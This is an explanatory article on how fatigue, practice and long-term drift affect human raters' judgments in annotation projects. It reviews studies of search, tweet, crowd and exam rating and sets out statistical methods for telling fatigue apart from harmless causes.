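A rater who has been working for an hour may miss a wrong date that they would have noticed in the first ten minutes. Fatigue here means that raters take less care with each item because of the work they have already done. Researchers can't observe this directly from ratings, so they look for its effects in rating logs, which record what each person chose, in what order and how quickly. Most of these effects can also have harmless causes, and the largest study is about people rating web pages, not language model outputs.

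### Signs of fatigue in rating logs

| Change during the session | How fatigue could cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per item | The rater skims or skips checks | The rater has learned the task |
| Less varied scores | The rater falls back on a safe score | The rater has settled on a standard |
| Longer runs of one label | The rater repeats a label without thinking | The label fits most of the later items |
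| More errors on items with known answers | The rater checks less carefully | The later items are harder |

Showing items in random order helps rule out some of the harmless causes, because later items should then be about as good and as difficult as earlier ones, but it does not remove the effects of practice.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) calls repeating a label without deliberation "autopilot" and counts runs of five or more identical labels as a sign of it. But careful raters also produce runs. If each label is independent of the one before, the average run length is

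1 / (1 − sum of p²)

where p is the share of each label. A rater who uses five scores equally often will have runs averaging 1.25 items. One who accepts 80% of outputs and rejects 20% will have runs averaging 3.1, so a batch of mostly good outputs produces long runs even when nobody is tired. To allow for this, an analyst can shuffle the labels within each part of the session and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

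Errors on items with known answers are the most direct sign of fatigue, because they show that ratings have become worse, not just different. If items have no known answer, a project can show some of them twice without telling the rater. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled sentences from research papers, marking some as "annoying". Of 80 hidden repeats, one annotator gave the same label to 61 and the other to 67.

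The second annotator also used "annoying" more often as the work went on, but the increase came between two batches labelled on different days. The annotator applied the label to 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers in the earlier batch and 10.0% in the later one, and the rate was flat within each batch. Fitting one line through the whole sequence would have made this difference between days look like a gradual change during the work.

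### Practice also makes raters faster

In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) analysed labels from 44 students who had sorted tweets about a US presidential debate by relevance and sentiment. The time per tweet fell over roughly the first 25 tweets and then levelled off. The paper also cites earlier studies in which crowd workers' labels became more reliable towards the end of a session.

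Räbiger and colleagues studied the effect of practice by comparing the first 25 tweets each student labeled with the next 25. They trained simple programs on either easy or difficult tweets to predict a student's labels, assuming that more reliable labels would give better predictions. For the first 25 tweets, the program trained on easy tweets did better than the one trained on difficult tweets in 13 of 54 comparisons and tied in 31. For the next 25, it did better in 36 of 54.

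One explanation is that beginners' mistakes on all kinds of tweets had hidden the difference between easy and difficult ones. The evidence is weak, because the 54 comparisons reused the same small set of labels. Räbiger and colleagues also discarded everything after the fiftieth tweet to avoid fatigue effects, so their results show how raters warm up but not when they tire.

Very fast answers can still be a sign of inattention. *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer* (2026) kept the 264 of 407 submissions in which participants answered at least five of six test items correctly. The median time per question was 4.5 seconds in the rejected submissions and 8.6 seconds in the others. This suggests that some participants paid little attention, but because the comparison is between different people, it doesn't show that anyone became less careful during the session.

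A rater's own pace after the first few dozen items is a better baseline for their speed. Practice could still make them faster after that, so a further increase is evidence of fatigue only alongside another sign, such as more errors.

### Scores rose during search-rating sessions at Microsoft

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, analysed hundreds of thousands of ratings collected for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Raters saw a search query and a web page, then chose one of five labels from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The raters had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and Microsoft audited their work. Because Microsoft paid them by the hour, they had little reason to rush.

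Thomas and colleagues defined a session as a series of labels with no break longer than an hour. Raters saw queries and pages in random order, and the analysis allowed for some raters being stricter than others. Three things changed as a session went on:

- Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour.
- Consecutive scores became more alike, with the difference between them shrinking by 0.016 points per label.
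- Each label took 0.16 seconds less than the one before.

Scores rose by only 1.09 points after an hour. One step on the scale is 25 points, so the rise is equivalent to raters scoring about one page in 23 a step higher than they would have at the start.

Raters' speed changed more than their scores. Scores rose by 0.013 points per label, which together with the hourly figure implies about 84 labels an hour, or 43 seconds each including pauses. At that pace, the last labels of an hour would take about 13 seconds less than the first. This is a rough estimate from averages, and the time per label could not keep falling at this rate indefinitely.

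#### Was it fatigue?

Thomas and colleagues think mental fatigue is the most likely explanation. Raters had to check several qualities of each page, such as expertise and whether it suited the user's location. A tired rater might skip these checks and assume the page was good enough, which would make scores higher, more alike and quicker to give. The researchers also suggest that the rating screen may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

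The evidence for fatigue comes from the scores and times, without a check on whether later labels were more often wrong. Practice could explain some of the same changes. New raters may score erratically until they have seen enough pages to settle on a standard, and their scores would then become more alike as they improved. Practice does not explain the rise in scores as easily, unless raters started out too strict.

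Two other biases in the data are unlikely to explain the pattern. Raters gave a page about half a point more for each earlier page they had seen from the same website, but the number of such pages had almost no correlation with time in the session. Raters' first label of a session also influenced later ones. If it was "bad", for example, later labels in the session were 9% more likely to be "bad". This influence faded after about ten labels, so it would make scores more alike at the start of a session, not later.

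The time of day is harder to separate from fatigue. Raters gave their lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. and higher ones in the morning and early afternoon, so someone who started work at dawn might give rising scores without getting tired. Within sessions, scores did rise especially fast at 8 and 9 a.m. and fall late at night. They also rose fast at 5 p.m., which the daily cycle explains less well. Thomas and colleagues suggest that fatigue may combine with other effects, but if raters tire at every hour, fatigue alone cannot explain why scores rise in daytime sessions and fall in late-night ones.

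#### How large the change was

The effect of an hour's work was much smaller than the differences between raters:

| Influence on a rating | Size on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| One more hour in the session | +1.09 |
| Day of the week | −1.02 to +1.22 |
| Time of day | −3.79 to +2.71 |
| Difference between the first and third quartile of raters | 13 |

The two ranges show how far scores moved from the overall average. According to the last row, a rater stricter than three quarters of the others would score about 13 points lower than one more lenient than three quarters of them. At the average rate of increase, scores would take twelve hours to rise that much. Replacing a strict rater with a lenient one could therefore change a score far more than extending the session.

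A small rise can still affect a comparison. Suppose raters spend one hour scoring model A's outputs and the next hour scoring model B's. They score B's outputs an hour later on average, so at the Microsoft rate B gains about one point regardless of quality. Thomas and colleagues usually see differences of at most a few points between versions of the search engine. Mixing the two models' outputs in random order would spread the rise evenly over both.

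These figures may not apply to language model outputs, because a long answer can take more effort to check than a web page, and pairwise comparison works differently from scoring. Thomas and colleagues also expect larger effects among workers who have less training, are subject to weaker quality control and have more reason to rush.

### Evidence from model outputs and conversations

Studies of people rating model outputs have mostly recorded how long the work took and whether raters felt tired, which is not enough to show that their judgment got worse. In a study by Popp and colleagues, raters took 61 minutes on average for pairwise comparison. Three of the five raters interviewed found it tedious or exhausting, and some said they had resorted to skimming.

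The length of the task was probably not the only reason. Comparing every pair of eight texts takes 28 comparisons, so each text appeared seven times. With ten criteria, raters made 280 judgments, at about 13 seconds each. Scoring the texts directly took only 80 judgments, at about 20 seconds each. The pairwise raters may have been faster per judgment because they already knew the texts, were skimming, or both. Popp and colleagues quote one participant who called the task "tiring" because it had many comparisons and some of the texts were similar.

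*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) mentions signs of fatigue "after an hour of annotating" in its conclusion, but gives no measurements to support this. In the study, ten employees of a technology company labelled conversations between customers and a chatbot, spending 25 minutes with a spreadsheet and 25 minutes with a new labelling tool. Half started with the spreadsheet and half with the new tool.

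The session lasted about 75 minutes, including training and questionnaires, with only 50 minutes for labelling. All ten participants completed more labels in the second block than in the first, whichever tool they used first. Henley and Piorkowski take this as a sign of learning. They measured speed, mental effort and ease of use, so we can't tell whether the later labels were less accurate.

For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each compared 60 pairs of stories written by models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answering six questions about every pair. At the median of 5.2 minutes per pair, this would take just over five hours, or about 45 minutes a day if spread evenly over the seven days they had.

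The researchers plotted the time each student spent on successive pairs and described the pace as stable. Four of the seven students said afterwards that they had not felt tired. Of the three who had felt tired, one said fatigue would have changed their answers and two said "maybe".

Students can skim at a steady pace, so a steady pace does not show that they were reading carefully. One student took a median of 108 seconds per pair. Each story had about 500 words, so reading both in full in that time would require more than 550 words a minute, even with no time spent on the questions. The researchers kept this student's votes because the student was an English major and professional reader with a consistent pace, and because leaving the votes out changed the overall results by less than two percentage points. This small change shows that the conclusions did not depend on this student, but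 it does not show that the student read every story.

Agreement among the seven students was very low (alpha of 0.07), which the researchers attribute to small differences in quality and to readers valuing different things. They could test for fatigue by comparing how often each student's vote matched the majority of the other six on that student's early and late pairs. But with agreement so close to chance, even severe fatigue might make little visible difference.

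Longer sessions do not necessarily feel harder. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people rated model responses as either text or audio. Audio sessions lasted 47 minutes on average and text sessions 27, but participants rated the difficulty of both at about 2.5 out of 5, and almost all of them finished. However, the sessions differed in format as well as length, and people can become less careful without the task feeling harder.

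No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have assigned people to shorter or longer sessions of rating model outputs and compared the quality of their ratings. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) includes simulations in which fatigue makes performance 2% or 4% worse, but those percentages are assumptions rather than measured effects.

Researchers could test the effect of session length directly by giving all raters the same outputs in random order. Half would work for an hour without stopping, and the rest would work for 20 minutes on each of three days. Hidden repeats and items with known answers would show whether the long session made ratings less consistent or less accurate.

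### Which pairs would tired raters get wrong?

Without such an experiment, the Bradley-Terry model can at least show what to look for. The quality gap in that model is relative to the raters' error, so if fatigue makes errors 25% larger, a gap of d shrinks to d / 1.25. The table gives the resulting agreement between two raters, along with a different case in which raters judge as well as before but guess on one pair in ten:

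| Quality gap d | Rested raters agree | Errors 25% larger | One choice in ten is a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 57% | 59% |
| 2 | 79% | 72% | 73% |
| 3 | 91% | 85% | 83% |
| 4 | 96% | 92% | 88% |

Both the 25% and the one in ten are invented for illustration, and nobody knows which is closer to what tired raters do.

If fatigue makes raters' errors larger, agreement falls most on pairs with a moderate gap in quality. The largest drop is about seven percentage points, when d is a little above 2. Agreement falls by almost nothing on very close pairs, because raters were already nearly guessing. It also falls less on very clear pairs, because even a careless reader can usually see which answer is better.

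If tired raters sometimes choose without reading, agreement falls most on the clearest pairs, by eight or nine points at a gap of 4 compared with two points at a gap of 1. A rater who skips an answer cannot notice that it is obviously bad. A project could check whether agreement falls on very clear pairs to help tell whether raters are reading less accurately or not reading at all.

#### Easy checks can miss fatigue

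Many projects test attention with pairs where one answer is obviously better. At a gap of 4, a rested rater gets 1.8% of these wrong. If the rater's errors grow by 25%, the rate rises to 3.9%, which is still low. A project would need about 970 checks from early in the session and 970 from late in it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change with the usual statistical test. If raters instead guess on one pair in ten, the error rate rises to 6.6%, and about 270 checks from each part would be enough.

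No single rater can answer that many checks, so a project would have to combine results from many raters. Harder checks help if errors have grown, because the error rate then changes by more percentage points. At a gap of 3, about 750 checks from each part would be enough. A test with a few obvious items, like the six in the style transfer study, is better at removing inattentive raters than at finding careful raters who have tired. A rater who guesses on one pair in ten would still get at least five of six such pairs right more than 90% of the time.

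#### Tired raters can agree more

Agreement could also rise as judgment gets worse, if tired raters all fall back on the same habit, such as choosing the answer on the left. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained workers two pages of search results that differed only in their background, one white and the other a neon green that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced raters comparing about 5,000 ordinary pairs, being on the left raised preference by only about 2%.

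Tired raters can agree more often even though they read less. Suppose the two answers in each pair are equally good and raters normally choose at random, so they agree half the time. If each tired rater picks the left answer without reading on a random half of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, each picks the left answer 75% of the time. Two tired raters who see the answers in the same positions then agree 62.5% of the time.

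Single scores could show the same effect. If everyone drifts towards "good", as the Microsoft raters may have done, raw agreement can increase even while raters miss more faults. To detect drift in comparisons, a project can swap the positions of the answers for half the raters and check whether the preference for one side grows during the session. For single scores, it can check whether raters still mark down outputs with known faults.

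### Breaks, varied work and session limits

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2013), the clearest trial of short breaks, measured how long people kept working. It tested brief diversions between tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When the work lasted for hours, workers who got these breaks were significantly more likely to continue. For rating Wikipedia articles, both a comic and a game had this effect. On a second task, the comic helped but the game made little difference.

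Breaks that relieve boredom could help raters both stay longer and judge better, but they could also lead people to continue until they are more tired than they would otherwise have been. The style transfer study gave every participant a compulsory break halfway through, so it provides no comparison with people who worked without one.

Varying the work might also relieve boredom, but it was associated with slightly lower accuracy in data from Microsoft on more than 300 million small tasks. Thomas and colleagues found that workers' accuracy on items with known answers was 0.3% lower for each additional kind of task they did in a day. The typical worker did about two kinds a day, so the difference was small for most people.

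The drop in accuracy does not prove that switching causes mistakes. Workers doing badly at one task may move to another, perhaps because they fear that the system will block them. A planned change of task every half hour might also help, even if frequent switching to avoid waiting for the next item would not. A trial would have to assign the task changes instead of letting workers choose them.

Thomas and colleagues suggest limiting how many documents a person labels in a session or a day, but they don't propose a number. The right limit probably depends on the material. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker described having to leave the computer "every 30 minutes or so" when labelling hate speech, although on other tasks they "would just keep going". This is one person's account, but it is a reason to set shorter sessions for violent or abusive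 outputs than for something like recipes.

In pairwise projects, cutting repetition may help as much as shortening the session. Popp and colleagues' raters saw every text seven times because the design included every possible pair. Giving each rater only some of the pairs would reduce the reading and the temptation to skim, but the project would need more raters to cover them all.

Thomas and colleagues recommend having raters judge some of the same items at different times, so that a change in the raters is not mistaken for a change in the product. In April 2021, a daily quality score for part of Bing, which normally varied by about 0.1 points, fell by almost 1.5 nearly overnight. Neither the rating system nor the workload had changed, and the researchers knew of no change to the search engine that could explain the drop. It came mainly from raters in a few countries and coincided with the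 start of a major religious festival, so the researchers suspect that some raters were tired or hungry, though they cannot prove it. The score returned to normal when Microsoft collected new labels.

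## Rating projects that last weeks, and evidence that quality holds steady

A night's sleep should relieve the tiredness that builds up during a session, but it won't bring back a rule that a rater has forgotten. Over several weeks, raters may slowly change how they read the guidelines or use the scale. This drift can affect ratings as much at the start of the day as at the end. To correct it, raters need to review the guidelines and worked examples.

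### Seven batches of Setswana tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* tracks agreement between annotators over a project that ran from March to May. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled the rest in seven batches of 500. The labelling tool recorded the time of every label.

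Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). The overall kappa of 0.76 counts as "excellent" on the study's scale, but it doesn't show how much lower agreement was in the last three batches.

The study uses Randolph's kappa, which, like Bennett's S, treats all labels as equally likely by chance. With five labels, the fall in kappa corresponds to a drop in raw agreement from about 94% to 68%. This correction for chance is too small because over 80% of the tweets had a final label of negative or neutral. If the share of each label stayed the same throughout, a correction based on those shares would still show a fall, from about 0.90 to 0.50, so the choice of coefficient did not cause the fall.

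About 70% of the disagreements were between the labels negative and neutral. Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral, and a tweet was negative only if it explicitly judged something. A rater who forgot this rule might start labelling all bad news as negative. The study is inconsistent about whether that happened. It reports in one place that confusion between negative and neutral grew in later batches, and in another that this confusion was stable while confusion grew across all pairs of labels. The first pattern would suggest that raters drifted on this one rule, and the second that they became less careful in general.

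Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 to 1.5 tweets in the practice round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three raters, and the study takes it as a sign that they were labelling on autopilot. But a drift in how often they used each label could have the same effect. By the formula for average run length, a careful rater who used each label as often as it appears in the final dataset would have runs averaging 1.56 tweets. If that rater drifted to labelling 60% of tweets neutral, 28% negative and 12% positive, the average would rise to 1.83, even if they still read every tweet.

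Speed did not predict agreement. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds during practice to under 9 by the sixth batch. Raters sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and had stopped getting much faster by the time agreement dropped sharply. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

### Tweets labelled within a minute

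The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last rater's label for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

The last column converts kappa to raw agreement, assuming five possible labels.

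Agreement drops as soon as the raters labelling a tweet are more than a minute apart, then stays the same for gaps of up to a day (second and third rows). The study suggests that raters who label a tweet within minutes of each other have similar energy and read borderline cases in a similar way. That does not explain the pattern well, because changes in energy or standards are unlikely to lower agreement so much within an hour and no further over the rest of the day.

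The students may instead have been working together. For a quarter of the dataset, all three labelled the same tweet within a minute, which at ten seconds per tweet puts them no more than about six tweets apart. According to the study, they worked independently and could not see one another's labels, but people sitting side by side can still talk. If they labelled two thirds of the first batch in step, with a kappa of 0.98, and the rest with a kappa of 0.80, the batch's kappa would be 0.92, as observed. Part of the later fall in kappa could then have happened only because they stopped working together.

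The gap between the first and last label averaged less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. The first three batches fell during normal lectures, the fifth coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of a university quarter, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. By the seventh batch, the raters had done more labelling, had longer gaps between sessions and were probably busier with their studies. Any of these changes could have lowered agreement, and the study's design can't separate their effects.

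Tiredness from labelling seems one of the less likely causes, because a batch takes about 75 minutes at nine seconds per tweet, and the raters took more and longer breaks in the later batches. But they may have been tired from studying, lost interest or forgotten the rules.

The tweets could also have become harder. Agreement barely varied with a tweet's length or with how confidently a program identified its language as Setswana, and the study concludes that difficulty was not the main cause. But neither measure captures irony, which the study cites as one reason negative and neutral were hard to tell apart. The study also doesn't describe shuffling the tweets before dividing them into batches.

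A first check would compare tweets labelled close together in time with tweets labelled far apart within a single batch, since the published comparison pools all the batches. A proper test would randomly assign tweets to be labelled on the same day or weeks apart, by raters who could not confer.

### Crowd workers whose accuracy held for months

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) found in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* that the quality of crowd workers' work hardly changed over long periods, although the researchers had expected it to decline. They studied three tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, all based on photographs: writing short descriptions, writing questions with answers, and checking whether other workers' questions and answers were right. The descriptions took nine months to collect, and the other two tasks took three months each.

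The main comparison covers people who completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, which took five to seven hours in total:

| Work | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

For the first two kinds of work, an item counted as correct if a majority of other workers accepted it. For checking, accuracy meant agreeing with the majority. The majority verdicts were stable over time. When three new workers voted on each of 15,000 items six months later, their majority verdict matched the original 99.3% of the time.

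Hata and colleagues call the changes insignificant. But the share of wrong descriptions rose from 2.1% to 3.4%, and judging by the spread they report, that is probably too large to be chance with 657 workers. Still, this decline in quality is small, and much smaller than the one in the Setswana project.

Workers' descriptions also changed in ways that accuracy did not capture. They became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of the people writing them fell back on generic sentences that would suit almost any photograph, which counted as correct because they were true. In a project that asks raters to justify their scores, the justifications might similarly become stock phrases before the scores get worse.

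These results provide little evidence about fatigue within a session. Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of all the tasks a worker did, so the halfway point could be the 50th task for one person and the 2,000th for another. Work done while tired at the end of each day would be spread across the whole period. The workers could also stop whenever they liked, unlike employees on a fixed shift.

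#### Who stays and who leaves

Raters who leave early can make a project's quality look steady when it isn't. Suppose half the raters begin with 95% accuracy and half with 85%, and everyone's accuracy falls by three points over a month. If all the weaker raters leave before the end, average accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, even though every rater has become less accurate.

Hata and colleagues avoid this mistake in their main comparison by following the same people from start to finish. But they include only workers who stayed for 100 tasks, about a quarter of those writing descriptions and around one in twenty of those doing the other work. People who noticed themselves getting bored or careless may have left before reaching 100, and those who reached it may have stopped as soon as their work began to suffer. The result therefore shows that people who choose to continue usually stay accurate,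 but not whether people would stay accurate if they had to continue.

A second experiment shows that quality can strongly affect who stays. Hata and colleagues had 1,134 workers check descriptions of photographs, including hidden test items with obvious answers. They randomly assigned each worker a required accuracy of either 96% or 70% on recent test items, and let only some workers see their rating. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so workers did not seem to lower their effort when the standard was low.

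The groups differed in who left. Of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped after it fell below the requirement. Among those who could see their rating but needed only 70%, almost everyone who fell below 70% carried on, and many recovered. A strict project can therefore end up with accurate raters because less accurate ones leave, even if nobody improves.

Individual workers were so consistent that their early work was a good guide to their later work. Among people who wrote questions and answers in at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to match the average. A project can use early accuracy to choose raters, but these tasks were short and mostly had clear answers. Choosing between two long answers takes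 more effort than deciding whether a photograph shows a sailboat, and there is no comparable standard for measuring whether the choice is accurate.

### Exam raters over a shift

Rating a spoken or written exam answer is closer to rating a model's output, because the rater applies a scoring guide to a long response. Testing organisations can also mix in answers that experts have already scored, which lets them measure raters' accuracy as well as their agreement.

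In *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) compared four work schedules for 72 raters of the speaking section of TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The schedules differed in the length of the whole shift and of each unbroken session. The raters scored roughly 14,000 recordings, including 5,446 with known scores.

Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions were more accurate and consistent on average, and also got more done. Raters were most accurate and consistent when they worked a six-hour shift in three two-hour sessions. This is better evidence of fatigue than the rising scores at Microsoft, because accuracy was measured directly against known scores. But the four arrangements had only about 18 raters each, if the groups were equal, so differences between people could explain some of the result.

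A much smaller study found that scores rose during a session, as they did at Microsoft. In *The effect of raters fatigue on scoring EFL writing tasks* (Mahshanian and Shahnazari, 2020), four teachers each scored and commented on 28 English essays in three hours. Two teachers read the essays in reverse order, so better essays at one end of the pile could not explain a rise for everyone. The last 12 essays each teacher read got higher scores than the first 16, and the last four got the highest scores and the fewest comments.

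The drop in comments suggests that the teachers were reading less closely, although they may also have tired of writing down the same faults. The essays had no known correct scores, so the early scores could have been too harsh. Mahshanian and Shahnazari also describe a 2011 study by Drave in which three raters scored essays on screen for four hours. The raters reported feeling tired, but their scores showed no effect. Each study had only three or four raters, which is too few to settle the question.

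#### Accuracy from day to day

Exam raters seem to stay accurate over days and weeks. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), by a researcher at the scoring company Measurement Incorporated, analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to short written answers from US school tests. Experts had already scored these answers, and the raters could not tell them apart from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 2, the raters' scores differed from the experts' by 0.16 points on average. This average did not change meaningfully over days, though some raters got better or worse.

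Evening raters were slightly less accurate than day raters, with an average error 0.012 points higher, even though their shift was shorter (3.75 hours rather than 6.5). They may have already worked another job that day, or the two shifts may have attracted different people. The answer being scored mattered far more, with differences between answers accounting for 22% of the variation in accuracy and differences between raters for about 3%.

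These raters had passed a qualifying test, and supervisors checked their accuracy and gave them feedback throughout. The steady average may be a result of this monitoring, so a project that never checks its raters can't assume the same stability.

A small average change can also result from drift in opposite directions. According to Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, essay raters became slightly stricter over time on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points. But a developer who uses separate scores for qualities such as organisation and grammar would still need to check each one for drift.

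Long breaks can reduce raters' accuracy as well as improve it. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that raters of essays for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school, became less accurate as the number of days between their scoring sessions grew. Forgetting can explain this decline, and may also help to explain the Setswana results, since those raters left longer gaps between sessions as the project went on.

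Raters don't need a refresher every day. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019), in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, studied calibration, in which raters score a set of sample essays to show that they still understand the guide. Among 46 experienced raters, the effect of calibrating on the first day lasted for at least three days of scoring. Together, the two GRE studies suggest that a refresher helps most after a long gap.

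### Telling drift from harder items

Agreement can fall during a long project because the raters have changed or because the items have. A change in the items is a particular risk with language models. If developers improve a model while people are rating it, later pairs of outputs may be closer in quality, which would lower agreement even if the raters had not changed.

To separate the two, a project can choose a fixed set of items at the start and mix them into the work throughout, without telling the raters which they are. It can then compare what happens on new items with what happens on the repeated ones:

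| New items | Repeated items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement falls | Raters give the same answers as before | The new items are harder |
| Agreement falls | Some raters' answers shift in one direction | Those raters have drifted |
| Agreement falls | Raters change their answers more often, in no particular direction | Raters are taking less care |
| Agreement is steady | All raters' answers shift in the same direction | The whole group has drifted |

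Agreement alone would never reveal the case in the last row.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* recommends relabelling some of the training tweets at the start of each batch. That would be easy, but the raters had already discussed those tweets and might remember the agreed labels. Tweets that nobody had discussed would be a better test. A project can also divide its repeated items into several sets and use them in turn, so that raters see each item less often.

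#### Comparing raters with their own earlier answers

Comparing each rater with their own earlier answers keeps differences in taste and strictness between raters from being mistaken for drift. The comparison still needs a baseline, because people change some of their answers even when their standards stay the same.

The direction of the changes can show whether a rater has drifted. For example, a rater might label 100 tweets again after a month and change 25 of them, 20 from neutral to negative and 5 the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 250 times, so the rater has probably drifted. With 20 repeated tweets, the same proportions would give four changes one way and one the other, which could easily be chance. A project with few repeated items can combine results from several raters, but that will hide drift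 if the raters move in opposite directions.

To find out whether raters are taking less care, a project should keep the same interval between an item's first rating and its repeat. Raters will match their own answers more often after a day than after a month because they remember more. A fair comparison would use items rated in the first week and repeated in the second, and items rated in the fifth week and repeated in the sixth. It should include only raters who took part in both periods, since weaker raters may have left in between.

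#### Choosing and ordering the items

The choice of repeated items can make raters seem to drift. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which an answer's second score is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whatever the first was. If a project repeats 90 answers that first got a 2 and 10 that first got a 1, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the raters seem to have become stricter. If it repeats 20 answers that first got a 2 and 80 that first got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same raters seem more lenient.

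Real scores are more reliable than this, but some high scores are always partly due to luck, so answers chosen for their high scores tend to score lower the next time. Choosing the repeated items at random avoids this problem. In *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections* (Li and Brown, 2013), raters rescored random samples of old answers when the same test was given again.

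A project that wants equal numbers of good and bad answers can use the correction that Donoghue and Sgammato tested in simulations. Some answers must have been scored twice in the first period. For example, the project can take all the answers that first got a 2 and compare the second scores they received at the time with the scores that raters give such answers now. Luck in the first score affects both groups equally, so any remaining difference points to drift.

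New items should come in random order too. This means holding some items back until there are enough to shuffle, which is awkward when a model changes every week. In that case, the project can mix older outputs into each new batch.

Giving each rater a separate random order would also let the project test whether the time between ratings affects agreement, which the Setswana study could not establish. By chance, two raters would see some items on the same day and others weeks apart, and the project could compare agreement on the two groups. Separate orders would make copying harder too, because raters sitting together would rarely have the same item on screen.
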